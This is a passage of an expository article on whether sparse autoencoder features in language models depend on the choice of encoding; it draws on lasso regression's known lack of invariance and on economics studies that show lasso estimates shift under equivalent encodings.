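# Do sparse autoencoder features depend on the choice of basis and encoding?

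## Lasso, sparse autoencoders and what invariance means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Only a few of the parts are active on any one input, and this sparsity singles out one decomposition from the many that would rebuild the activity equally well. Statisticians have used sparsity for longer, most notably in lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A known weakness of lasso is that its answer can change when the analyst rewrites the same variables in an equivalent form. If SAEs share this weakness, the parts they find may reflect the choice of encoding rather than how the network works.

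### Least squares and lasso

Linear regression predicts a response from other variables, the regressors, by giving each regressor a coefficient and adding up the products. Let $y$ be the column of observed responses, $X$ the table with one row per observation and one column per regressor, and $\beta$ the vector of coefficients. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error:

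$$\min_\beta \; \tfrac12\,\|y - X\beta\|_2^2$$

Lasso, which Tibshirani (1996) introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, adds a charge for large coefficients:

$$\min_\beta \; \tfrac12\,\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|_1, \qquad \|\beta\|_1 = \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of the vector, and the analyst sets its weight $\lambda$. L0 is the number of non-zero entries. Tibshirani formulated the lasso with a cap on the L1 norm instead of a penalty, which is equivalent for a suitable $\lambda$. He was partly motivated by interpretation, because an analyst with many regressors often wants the few with the strongest effects, and OLS almost never returns a coefficient of exactly zero.

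Lasso's tendency to return zeros is easiest to see when the regressors are orthonormal (uncorrelated and of unit length), because each coefficient can then be solved for separately. If OLS gives $b_j$, lasso gives $\operatorname{sign}(b_j)\max(|b_j|-\lambda,\,0)$. With $\lambda = 1$, OLS coefficients of 3 and −0.4 become 2 and 0. Ridge regression, an older method that penalizes squared coefficients, turns them into 1.5 and −0.2 when the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2$. It shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero. The two methods differ because of the slope of the penalty near zero, as *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) explains. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so moving a coefficient away from zero immediately adds $\lambda$ per unit to the penalty, and the coefficient stays at zero unless the fit improves faster than that. The square is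 flat at zero, so a small first step adds almost nothing to the penalty.

Tibshirani also illustrates the case of two coefficients. The points whose L1 norm is within a given limit form a square with its corners on the axes. Ellipses of equal error grow outward from the OLS solution and often touch the square first at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The corresponding region for ridge is a circle, which has no corners and no preferred directions. The square's preferred directions are the axes, which represent the regressors as the analyst chose to write them.

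Lasso therefore assumes sparsity, meaning that a few non-zero coefficients suffice, exactly or nearly, in the representation the analyst is using. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, informally describes many real signals as sparse "when viewed through the right lens". Suppose a response equals twice the difference between evening and morning temperature. Expressing it takes two non-zero coefficients, 2 and −2, if the regressors are the two temperatures, but only one if they are the mean and the difference. The two encodings are equivalent because an invertible linear map converts one to the other without losing information. OLS makes the same predictions from either, but the L1 norm of the exact coefficients is 4 in the first encoding and 2 in the second.

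### Concepts as directions

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, the activation vector $h$. In a transformer, the standard architecture, the sublayers add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a direction one sublayer adds stays in the sum until a later sublayer cancels it. Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream or on the activations inside a single sublayer.

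The individual entries of $h$, the neurons, make poor units of explanation. In a small language model Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They offered superposition as a likely cause. On this hypothesis a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, so that

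$$h \approx \sum_j f_j\, w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the direction for concept $j$ and $f_j$ is how strongly the concept is present. The idea that concepts correspond to directions in this way goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis.

When there are more directions than dimensions, some must overlap. An example from Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity makes this tolerable. Three unit directions, each representing a concept, lie in a plane 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present with strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the concept exactly, so two dimensions can represent three concepts. But if all three are present with equal strength, the directions sum to zero and the activation is the same as when no concept is present, so the scheme works only if few concepts occur together.

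Neurons can also respond to several concepts without any superposition. Shi and colleagues take two concepts that lie along two neuron axes and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, though the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. This mixing comes from the coordinate system, and describing the network by directions instead of neurons removes it. But the method for finding the directions may itself depend on the coordinates.

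### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $h$ with $m$ entries into a longer vector $z$ with $M$ entries, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = D z + b_d = b_d + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $W_e$ and $D$ are matrices, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets (biases), and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets many entries to zero. The vector $z$ is the code for the input, and each of its entries is a latent. The column $d_i$ of $D$ is the atom of latent $i$, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. Together the atoms make up the dictionary. Much of the literature calls both latents and atoms "features". Shi and colleagues prefer "latents" because a match with the network's own concepts is what the method is meant to establish.

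Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

averaged over many activations, where $S$ may be the L1 or the L0 of the code, as *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) notes. The atoms normally have length 1. Without some such rule the L1 charge would be meaningless: halving every latent and doubling every atom leaves the reconstruction as it was and cuts the L1 in half. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives this scaling ambiguity as the reason for the constraint.

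Dictionary sizes vary widely. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations from a sublayer with 512 neurons. Most of their detailed analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 atoms. Later groups trained dictionaries of up to 16 million atoms on GPT-4 and 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the latter were ever active. Shi and colleagues warn against treating dictionary size as a count of concepts, because researchers choose the size.

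Three forms of SAE recur in the experiments. They differ in how they make the code sparse, and a set of encoder outputs before $\sigma$, say 3, 1.2, 0.4 and −2, is enough to show it:

| Form | What $\sigma$ does | Where the sparsity comes from | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | sets negative values to zero | L1 term in the loss | 3, 1.2, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | keeps the k largest values | $\sigma$ itself, with no penalty | 3, 1.2, 0, 0 |
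| JumpReLU, with every threshold at 1.5 | keeps values above a threshold learned for each latent | L0 term in the loss | 3, 0, 0, 0 |

The ReLU form came first. Its L1 term sets some latents to zero but also shrinks those that remain active, just as lasso turned a 3 into a 2 above, and this shrinkage makes the reconstruction less accurate. TopK and JumpReLU control the number of active latents more directly.

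The kinship with lasso goes deeper than a shared penalty. Hold the dictionary fixed, leave out the bias, and look for the best code for one activation:

$$\min_z \; \tfrac12\,\|h - D z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

This is lasso, with the activation as the response, the atoms as regressors and the code as coefficients (SAEs usually also require the coefficients to be nonnegative). Bricken and colleagues describe it as the inner problem of dictionary learning. OLS can't determine a unique code here, because 512 neurons and 4,096 atoms give 512 equations for 4,096 unknowns. As long as the atoms span the space, infinitely many codes reproduce the activation perfectly, so we need a sparsity criterion to select one.

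An SAE's encoder produces the code in a single pass instead of solving this problem for each input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, compare SAEs with two older methods. In sparse coding, the dictionary is given and an optimiser searches for the code. Classical dictionary learning also learns the dictionary, as an SAE does, but it alternates between searching for codes and updating the dictionary. The SAE's single pass may return a worse code than a search would, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this difference the amortization gap. Bricken and colleagues accepted the weaker method partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also feared that a stronger method might recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot access. Judging by Shi and colleagues, this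 concern has not yet been tested empirically.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Complaints that SAE features are "arbitrary" or "unreliable" can mean different things. A result is *invariant* if a change of coordinates doesn't affect it. For example, rotating a cloud of points doesn't change the distances between them. A result is *equivariant* if it changes by the same map as the data. If the cloud rotates by 30 degrees, its average point does too. It is natural to ask that atoms be equivariant, since they are directions in activation space and should rotate with it, and that the code be invariant, since it lists how active each latent is.

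A dictionary is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it, up to the order and scale of its atoms. By contrast, the sums of pairs of numbers don't determine the pairs, however many sums you collect. Nelson and colleagues use a version of identifiability suited to SAEs: two models trained separately on infinite data must have nearly the same atoms and codes once their latents are matched up, allowing for differences in order and sign. This definition doesn't require the atoms to be the network's true concepts, which nobody can check directly without already knowing those concepts.

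*Stability* is how consistently an atom reappears in practice when someone retrains the same SAE from a different random starting point. An atom for French text that appears in nine runs out of ten is fairly stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measure stability as the chance that a closely similar atom reappears in an independent run.

A method can have one of stability, invariance and identifiability without the others. Lasso on a fixed set of well-behaved regressors is perfectly stable, because it has one solution and every run of the software finds it, but it is not invariant to an equivalent encoding of those regressors. A training method's dictionary could rotate exactly with the data and still differ from one starting point to another. If a researcher always starts training from the same point, the same atoms may come out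 each time even though others fit the data just as well, so the result would be stable but not identifiable. Agreement between runs is therefore not evidence of invariance, and runs can disagree for reasons other than the choice of coordinates.

### The argument from lasso

The worry about SAEs can now take the form of an argument.

- **Premise 1.** Lasso is not invariant to equivalent encodings of its regressors.
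- **Premise 2.** SAEs rest on the same kind of sparsity as lasso.
- **Conclusion.** SAE features are artefacts of the encoding.

Both mathematics and data support the first premise. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026) found in *The Fragility of Sparsity* that re-encodings with no effect on OLS could move sparsity-based estimates by two standard errors or more. The inner problem above supports the second premise, because with an L1 penalty it is exactly lasso. TopK and JumpReLU instead limit or penalise the number of active latents, but that number also depends on the atoms used to write the code.

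*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that launched the method, raises the prospect of a complete list of a model's features that could help guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. If the conclusion held, that list would change with the encoding and could hardly serve this purpose. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) already cautions that an SAE does not reveal "the" unique feature basis.

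But the argument has a gap, because the analyst supplies the regressors in a regression, whereas training finds the atoms of an SAE. Rewriting every activation $h$ as $Ah$, for some invertible matrix $A$, changes the response in the inner problem but leaves the choice of regressors open. Training could in principle find the atoms $Ad_i$ and keep the same codes as before, in which case the re-encoding would do no harm. Whether it does so depends on $A$, the loss and the unit-length rule. Learning the atoms may also make matters worse, since, as Nelson and colleagues point out, a learned dictionary can be non-identifiable in more ways than a fixed one.

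"Encoding" is thus ambiguous in the conclusion. It may mean the coordinates in which someone records the activations or the set of atoms in which the code expresses a concept. An ordinary change of basis changes the coordinates, while Lasso's trouble with its regressors concerns the choice of atoms.

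## Why lasso estimates depend on how the regressors are written

Lasso charges for the size of the coefficients, and the coefficients depend on how the analyst writes the regressors, even when the predictions do not. The algebra is short. Let $W$ be the column of $p$ regressor values for one observation and $\gamma$ the column of coefficients, so that the prediction is $W^\top\gamma$. An equivalent encoding replaces $W$ with $AW$, where $A$ is an invertible $p \times p$ matrix. To keep the prediction the same, the coefficients must become

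$$\tilde\gamma = (A^{-1})^\top \gamma, \qquad \text{since} \qquad (AW)^\top (A^{-1})^\top \gamma = W^\top \gamma$$

When the mean and difference of two temperatures replace the temperatures themselves, this formula turns the coefficients 2 and −2 into 0 and 2.

OLS minimizes only squared error. Both encodings can produce the same sets of predictions with the same errors, so OLS gives the same predictions under both, and its coefficients follow the formula exactly. In the terms of the previous section, its predictions are invariant and its coefficients equivariant. Lasso also adds a penalty, which changes from $\lambda\|\gamma\|_1$ to $\lambda\|(A^{-1})^\top\gamma\|_1$ with the new regressors. Running lasso on them is therefore the same as running it on the old ones with a different penalty. Apart from a common factor that $\lambda$ can absorb, the L1 norm stays the same for every $\gamma$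 only if $A$ only reorders regressors or flips their signs. The L0 norm also stays the same when single regressors are rescaled, because non-zero coefficients stay non-zero, but mixing regressors together can change both norms.

### Three groups, two baselines

Mixing is routine when a regressor is a category, such as a person's occupation. The analyst usually picks one category as the baseline and gives each of the others a dummy, a regressor that equals 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The intercept represents the baseline, and each dummy's coefficient is the gap between its category and the baseline. Changing the baseline mixes the dummies with one another and with the intercept.

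Suppose three groups have one observation each, with responses of 5, 5 and 1. The loss is half the summed squared error, and the penalty weight is 1. Two rules are enough to find the lasso solution. If a dummy's coefficient is non-zero, lasso has shrunk it until that group's residual (response minus fitted value) is 1 in absolute value, because shrinking it slightly further would raise the loss by as much as it lowers the penalty. The three residuals must also sum to zero, because the intercept carries no penalty.

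With the first group as baseline, the third group's coefficient is negative and its residual is −1, so its fitted value is 2. The second group's coefficient is zero, so the first two groups share a fitted value. Their residuals must sum to 1, so their shared fitted value is 4.5. With the third group as baseline, the first two groups each have a non-zero coefficient and a residual of 1, so their fitted values are 4. The third group's residual must then be −2, so its fitted value is 3.

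| Baseline | Exact intercept | Exact dummy coefficients | L1 | L0 | OLS fit | Lasso fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 5 | 0, −4 | 4 | 1 | 5, 5, 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 2 |
| Third group | 1 | 4, 4 | 8 | 2 | 5, 5, 1 | 4, 4, 3 |

OLS estimates the gap between the first and third groups at 4. On the same data with the same penalty weight, lasso estimates it at 2.5 with one baseline and 1 with the other. With the second baseline, the gap is the difference between two coefficients, so the penalty shrinks it twice.

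The choice of baseline also determines which groups lasso can merge. Setting a dummy's coefficient to zero merges that category with the baseline, and *R2VF* (2025), which presents a method for clustering categories, objects that this gives the baseline too much weight. If the first group's response is raised from 5 to 6, lasso with the first group as baseline fits 5, 5 and 2, merging the first two groups. With the third group as baseline, it fits 5, 4 and 3 and keeps them separate.

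### Three studies from economics

Theorists have long known that lasso lacks invariance. Kolesár and colleagues set out to measure how much it matters in published research, where economists use lasso mainly to choose control variables. The model is

$$Y = D\beta + W^\top\gamma + U$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $D$ the treatment of interest, $W$ the controls and $U$ the error. Only $\beta$, the effect of the treatment, is of interest. In the most popular procedure, post-double-selection, one lasso picks controls that predict the outcome and another picks controls that predict the treatment. OLS then estimates $\beta$ with all the controls that either lasso picked.

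Kolesár and colleagues surveyed the 50 most-cited empirical papers that cite this procedure or its close relatives. Three used ordinary lasso, and the other 47 used variants of post-double-selection. In 76% of these, the text did not make clear which encoding of the controls the researchers had used. Yet in 81%, the researchers had to choose which redundant columns to drop, how to centre variables before squaring or multiplying them, or both, and these choices affect the result. Most of the papers also did not need sparsity to get an estimate, because OLS was available. Only one had more controls than observations, and in 62% the controls numbered less than a fifth of the observations.

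They then re-estimated three studies under different encodings, all of them equivalent for OLS, and left the other settings at the software's defaults.

- Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2014), who introduced post-double-selection, applied it to the effect of abortion on crime in 48 US states. Their controls fill 303 columns, of which 9 are redundant. One source of redundancy is a dummy for concealed-carry laws that is non-zero only 21 times but multiplies 24 other variables. There are about 3 trillion ways to choose which columns to drop, and Kolesár and colleagues sampled from them at random.
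- Ferrara (2022) asked whether the deaths of semi-skilled white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the South. Delaware alone has 33 controls of its own and only 15 observations. This study selects controls by their t-statistics in an OLS regression and not by lasso, so the fragility isn't peculiar to the L1 penalty.
- Enke (2020) related voters' moral values to their support for Donald Trump, with categorical controls such as county and occupation. Each set of categories needs a baseline.

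Centring matters because shifting a variable turns a single power of it into a sum of several powers. If a response equals $(x-3)^2$, an analyst who subtracts 3 before squaring needs one coefficient, while one who uses the raw variable has to fit $x^2 - 6x + 9$, which takes two coefficients and an intercept. Kolesár and colleagues compared the raw variables with four common alternatives: subtracting the mean, subtracting the median, and rescaling the variable to run from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1.

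They also tried two less common encodings. In one, each dummy stands for a randomly chosen subset of categories instead of a single category. In the other, they standardised each variable and shifted it by an offset between −1 and 1 before building Hermite polynomials, which suit normally distributed variables. The table gives the estimates of $\beta$, with standard errors in brackets in the two columns of single estimates.

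| Outcome | n | p | OLS | Original method | Baselines and dropped columns | Centring | Subsets of categories | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 576 | 294 | 0.006 (0.755) | −0.160 (0.112) | −0.216 to −0.109 | −0.160 to −0.122 | not tried | −0.239 to 0.107 |
| Property crime | 576 | 294 | −0.154 (0.223) | −0.110 (0.045) | −0.137 to −0.054 | −0.127 to −0.078 | not tried | −0.193 to −0.011 |
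| Murder | 576 | 294 | 2.240 (2.819) | −0.131 (0.146) | −0.225 to −0.061 | −0.149 to −0.066 | not tried | −0.338 to 0.128 |
| Semi-skilled Black workers | 4,903 | 2,252 | 0.118 (0.126) | 0.548 (0.167) | 0.242 to 0.657 | 0.482 to 0.548 | 0.401 to 0.685 | 0.397 to 0.646 |
| Trump vote minus average Republican vote | 2,452 | 978 | −3.68 (1.42) | −1.92 (0.94) | −2.12 to −1.84 | not tried | −2.33 to −1.48 | not tried |
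| Trump vote, 2016 election | 2,852 | 1,068 | −12.40 (1.36) | −12.34 (1.05) | −12.36 to −11.96 | not tried | −12.95 to −11.20 | not tried |
| Trump vote, primaries | 1,544 | 824 | −5.32 (2.66) | −7.78 (1.54) | −8.62 to −7.72 | not tried | −9.27 to −7.08 | not tried |

The OLS column is the same under every encoding, but researchers want an alternative because OLS can be much less precise. For violent crime, its standard error is almost seven times that of post-double-selection.

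Dropping different columns moves the crime estimates by 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors and the estimate for Black workers by more than three. The property crime estimate is 2.4 standard errors from zero in the original encoding, but dropping other columns can bring it to −0.054 with a standard error of 0.047, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Shifting the variables by an offset can reverse the sign of the estimated effects on violent crime and murder.

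The voting study's result is more robust. Changing the baselines moves its estimates by between a third and a half of a standard error, and using random subsets of categories moves them by 0.9 standard errors or more, but every estimate stays negative. How fragile a result is appears to depend on the application.

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest estimate found among many encodings, so it would tend to widen as more encodings were tried, and it is a poor guide to how much the estimates from two typical encodings differ. Three studies are also too few to establish how often published results are this sensitive to the encoding. But the standard error reported with a lasso-based estimate treats the encoding as fixed, and in all three studies the choice of encoding adds a spread of similar size to that error.

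### How rare sparse encodings are

These shifts would matter less if most reasonable encodings were sparse, since the estimates would then have a common target. Kolesár and colleagues examine this with a thought experiment. They suppose that some encoding is as sparse as possible, with a single non-zero coefficient, but the researcher doesn't know which it is and picks an equivalent one at random. They then ask how likely the new encoding is to be sparse enough.

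When the number of controls $p$ grows in proportion to the number of observations, "sparse enough" for valid inference about $\beta$ means that some $s$ of the controls predict almost as well as all of them, with a mean squared error of order $s/p$, where $s$ is small compared with $\sqrt{p}/\log p$. This bound is about 5 for 1,000 controls and 11 for 10,000. The condition describes a rate of growth, so these figures only indicate the scale, but they show that the condition is strict.

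The first theorem covers the largest family, all rotations of the controls. For any coefficient vector, some rotation makes it perfectly sparse and another makes all its entries equal. A random rotation makes the coefficients look like independent draws from a normal distribution, rescaled to keep the vector's length. Among 1,000 such draws, the ten largest in magnitude typically account for only about 8% of the sum of squares, so a few coefficients can't approximate the whole vector. According to the theorem, the logarithm of the probability of a sparse result is of order $-\tfrac{p}{4}\log p$. If that expression were exact, the probability would be $p^{-p/4}$, which is below $10^{-21}$ for $p$ of 50 or more.

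The second theorem deals with categorical controls. If all but $s$ of the $p$ categories have the same effect, a baseline picked at random belongs to the large common group with probability $1 - s/p$, which is close to 1, and then only $s$ coefficients are non-zero. Other simple patterns can require many more. Suppose the outcome depends on age only through whether a person is over 50, and the data cover ages 21 to 80. One dummy for "over 50" captures this fully. But if the baseline is a single age, whichever age it is, the 30 ages on the other side of the threshold all need non-zero coefficients.

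To cover such cases, Kolesár and colleagues let each dummy stand for a subset of the categories. The true model uses one subset, which leaves out $K$ categories, where $K$ is a fixed share of $p$ as $p$ grows. The researcher draws subsets at random, including each category with probability $q \le 1/2$. For large $p$, the chance of a sparse encoding is at most $(1-q+\varepsilon)^K$, where $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small. If $q = 1/2$, $K = 50$ and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the bound is about $10^{-15}$.

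**Offsets.** The third theorem uses Hermite polynomials of a single normally distributed variable $z$. The outcome depends on just one of them, the highest-order one, but evaluated at $z+\lambda$ and not at $z$ ($\lambda$ here is the offset, not the penalty weight). The second-order polynomial, $z^2 - 1$, shows what happens. Evaluated at $z + \lambda$ it becomes

$$(z+\lambda)^2 - 1 = (z^2 - 1) + 2\lambda z + \lambda^2$$

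so one term has turned into three, and higher orders spread over many more. If the researcher ignores the offset, sparsity survives only when $\lambda$ is small compared with $1/\log p$. For an offset drawn at random between 0 and 1, the probability of this shrinks faster than $1/\log p$, which is far slower than in the other two theorems. When sparsity does fail, though, it fails badly, with many coefficients growing without limit as $p$ increases.

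Lasso is useful when high-order polynomial terms matter, and in that case small changes to the polynomials cause very large changes in the coefficients. Kolesár and colleagues acknowledge that if the outcome depends smoothly on $z$, a few low-order terms capture it and the offset hardly matters. But then the researcher can simply include those terms and doesn't need lasso.

Researchers don't choose their controls at random. Someone who codes the age dummy as "over 50" has a reason for it, and we can't tell from the theorems how often such reasons are good. The theorems still matter because sparse rotations are so rare that the few rotations researchers consider probably won't include one, unless something in how they choose favours sparsity. Software defaults, such as dropping whichever category comes first, don't favour it.

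### Repairs and their limits

Most textbooks recommend standardising the regressors before fitting lasso, which means dividing each column by its standard deviation. Without some form of scaling, recording a length in centimetres instead of metres would make its coefficient 100 times smaller and nearly exempt it from the penalty. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, show that the estimates also depend on which scaling method is used. They fitted lasso to the triazines dataset after standardising and again after dividing each column by its largest absolute value. The five largest coefficients under the first method were all exactly zero under the second.

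Their analysis of columns of zeros and ones explains such differences. If a fraction $q$ of the entries are ones, the column's variance is $q(1-q)$. With $n$ observations, uncorrelated columns and no noise, dividing the column by $s$ and converting the coefficient back to the original scale turns a true coefficient $\beta$ into

$$\operatorname{sign}(\beta)\,\max\!\left(|\beta| - \frac{\lambda s}{n\,q(1-q)},\; 0\right)$$

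The scale therefore sets how much lasso shrinks rare categories relative to common ones. For a true coefficient of 1 and $\lambda/n = 0.05$, the formula gives:

| Column divided by | Estimate when half the entries are ones | Estimate when 99% are ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Dividing by the variance treats the two columns alike, but it also amplifies noise in the unbalanced one. Larsson and Wallin conclude that scaling is part of the model, not a step that comes before it.

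Scaling the columns doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline, because scaling multiplies each column by a number, whereas a new baseline mixes columns. In the three-group example every dummy has the same variance, so standardising changes the strength of the penalty equally in both encodings, and the estimates still disagree. The lasso estimates in the table of economic studies also changed with the encoding, even though they come from software that standardises the columns by default.

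*Lasso with Latents* (Kelner, Koehler and colleagues, 2024) studies regressors that are strongly correlated because a few unobserved variables drive them. Lasso on standardised columns can fail here even though it would succeed with another scaling. The paper's algorithm looks for such a scaling by checking how much of each column's variance remains after fitting it with sparse combinations of the other columns. Where little remains, it halves that column's squared scale and checks again. The number of observations it needs grows with the square of the number of non-zero coefficients, and Kelner and colleagues give evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better. But this method also assumes that the coefficients are sparse in the columns supplied, so it does not help an analyst whose encoding has no sparse solution.

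Other repairs change the penalty. Group lasso groups all the dummies for one categorical variable and penalizes the length of the group's coefficient vector (the square root of the sum of squares), so that the whole variable enters or leaves the model together. Detmer and Slawski (2018) point out in *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* that this alone does not make the fit independent of the encoding. In the three-group example, the exact coefficients have length 4 with the first group as baseline and about 5.7 with the third. Their remedy is to penalize the length of the group's contribution to the fitted values, after subtracting its mean. The responses 5, 5 and 1 differ from their mean by 4/3, 4/3 and −8/3, and the vector of these differences has length about 3.27 under every encoding. With a penalty weight of 1, the fit is 4.59, 4.59 and 1.82, whatever the baseline.

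This works because equivalent encodings share only their fitted values. However, lasso no longer selects within the variable, so it can drop occupation as a whole but can't show that only two occupations matter. The analyst also still has to decide which columns form a group.

Ollier and Viallon (2015), in *Regression modeling on stratified data with the lasso*, keep the selection and remove the baseline instead. They study populations divided into strata, such as subtypes of a cancer, where each regressor may have a different effect in each stratum. The usual method writes these effects as deviations from a reference stratum, and they prove that its success in finding the true deviations depends on which stratum is the reference. Their alternative gives every stratum a deviation from a common value, which lasso also estimates and which is a kind of median of the effects. For the three groups,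 this means keeping all three dummies, and it yields 4.5, 4.5 and 2, the same as the more favourable baseline. For linear models, they show that the method does nearly as well as if the best reference stratum for each regressor were known in advance. It has a drawback for the economists' use, because Kolesár and colleagues note that the conditions behind standard lasso theory can fail when a regression includes all the dummies of a variable along with an intercept.

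Other methods penalise differences between the categories' coefficients. Fused lasso does this for neighbouring categories when they have a natural order, as ages do. All-pairs penalties do it for every pair, so they need no baseline, and the penalty for the three groups is 0 + 4 + 4 however the analyst codes them. Behdin, Benbaki and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling with Categorical Features via Exact Fusion and Sparsity Regularisation*, directly penalise the number of distinct coefficient values and the number of non-zero ones. The largest cluster of categories then gets a coefficient of zero, so the data determine the baseline. The paper also describes a version in which the user fixes the baseline, but generally advises against it because the coefficients may not be sparse relative to that baseline.

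All these penalties handle the choice of baseline, and Kolesár and colleagues accept that they may make estimates less fragile. But they look hard to extend to the designs used in practice, because two of the three economic studies have redundant columns that come from interactions and scarce data, as in Delaware, not from the choice of baseline.

Penalties that merge categories also rest on the assumption that the categories fall into a few types, with nearly identical effects within each type. This may be wrong for occupations. Kolesár and colleagues suggest that an occupation may instead combine a few underlying skills, each of which adds its own effect. If there are three skills, each of which a job either requires or doesn't, occupations can have eight distinct effects, leaving nothing to merge, even though three coefficients describe them all. An analyst would miss this structure by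 merging occupations instead of coding them by skill.

Kolesár and colleagues consider trying every encoding and reporting the union of the confidence intervals, but they see two obstacles. First, there are far too many encodings. In Ferrara's study, there are more than 86 million ways to drop the surplus Delaware controls alone. Second, the union is valid only if at least one of the encodings is sparse, which is in doubt.

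### Why the encoding is an assumption

Every flexible method has settings that affect the answer, and lasso's penalty weight is a well-known example. *Estimation in high-dimensional linear regression* (2025) uses post-double-selection to test the convergence hypothesis, that poorer economies tend to catch up with richer ones. Whether the estimate differs significantly from zero depends on the rule for setting the penalty. Why, then, does the encoding deserve more concern than any other setting?

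Kolesár and colleagues answer that the two choices differ in what happens as the data grow. If the coefficients are sparse in the chosen encoding, a wide range of rules for setting the penalty will give valid inference in large samples. The choice among them matters for the sample at hand, and more data makes it matter less. If the coefficients are not sparse in that encoding, the guarantee itself is gone. More observations do not bring it back as long as the number of controls grows along with them. (With a fixed number of controls and a penalty that fades relative to the data, lasso would approach OLS in any encoding and the problem would disappear.)

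The three groups show why adjusting the penalty can't substitute for the right encoding. With responses of 5, 5 and 1, an adjustment happens to work, since halving the penalty with the third group as baseline gives 4.5, 4.5 and 2, the same fit as the other baseline. But with responses of 6, 5 and 1, the first group as baseline gave 5, 5 and 2, and no penalty reproduces that fit with the third as baseline. The first two groups then have different fitted values until the penalty is large enough to make all three equal.

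Kolesár and colleagues therefore call the encoding a substantive modelling choice. A researcher who uses lasso to select controls has to argue from knowledge of the subject that a few coefficients should suffice in that encoding, as they would defend any other assumption behind a causal claim. This makes lasso much less appealing to economists, who adopted it partly because it seemed to choose controls automatically. Kolesár and colleagues also devised two tests that use the data to partially check the sparsity assumption. They recommend OLS when $p$ is well below $n$.

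They apply the warning less strongly to prediction. Someone who forecasts many outcomes cares about average accuracy, which may hold steady even when individual forecasts shift with the encoding, and can measure it on data held back from the fitting. Held-back data do not contain the true value of a single causal effect. SAEs serve both kinds of purpose. It is easy to test an SAE's reconstruction on new activations, but a claim that one of its latents represents a concept the network uses is more like a claim about a single coefficient, and good reconstruction does not show that the claim is true.

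## Testing the sparsity assumption in a regression

A researcher who argues that an encoding is sparse will find it difficult to test this directly with data, because the condition for valid inference in the previous section restricts only how fast $s$, the number of controls that matter, may grow with $p$. It does not determine whether 10 or 30 important controls would be too many among the 294 in the crime data.

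### Why non-zero coefficients are hard to count

The researcher could get around this by naming a limit, say five non-zero coefficients, but Carpentier and Verzelen (2017) point out a further problem in *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model*. If a coefficient vector has one large entry and all its zeros are changed to values too small to detect, the count of non-zero entries jumps from one to the full length of the vector, yet the data look almost the same. Data can therefore show that a vector has more than five non-zero entries, but not that it has five or fewer. Their estimator of the count therefore tests "none", "at most one", "at most two" and so on, and with high probability returns a number no larger than the true count.

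In *Optimal Sparsity Testing in Linear regression Model* (2019), Carpentier and Verzelen study regressions with at least as many regressors as observations. The null hypothesis is that at most $k_0$ coefficients are non-zero, for a $k_0$ fixed in advance. They measure violations of this hypothesis by removing the $k_0$ largest entries of the coefficient vector and taking the length of what remains. They then work out how large this length must be for a test to detect the violation reliably.

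For independent regressors and a known noise level, their procedure combines several tests. One estimates the coefficients with a version of lasso, corrects the estimates on fresh data, and rejects if more than $k_0$ of them are clearly non-zero. Another keeps only the $k_0$ largest lasso estimates and rejects if they leave more unexplained variation in fresh data than noise would. When $k_0$ is large, further tests add up weak evidence across all regressors, so they can detect too many small coefficients without identifying which ones. These coefficients can be smaller than individually identifiable ones by a factor of order $\log p$ (about 9 for 10,000 regressors).

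No test works if $k_0$ is as large as the number of observations $n$, because $n$ regressors can fit $n$ outcomes perfectly. Testing becomes extremely hard at a much smaller $k_0$, of order $n/\log p$. The greater obstacle for an economist is that lasso theory doesn't specify which $k_0$ to test, so she could reject "at most five nonzero coefficients" and still not know whether her confidence interval is wrong.

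Kolesár and colleagues test two consequences of sparsity instead of the count, which avoids choosing a $k_0$. They use OLS for both tests, so they assume that $p$ is smaller than $n$ but grows in proportion to it.

### Comparing the estimates

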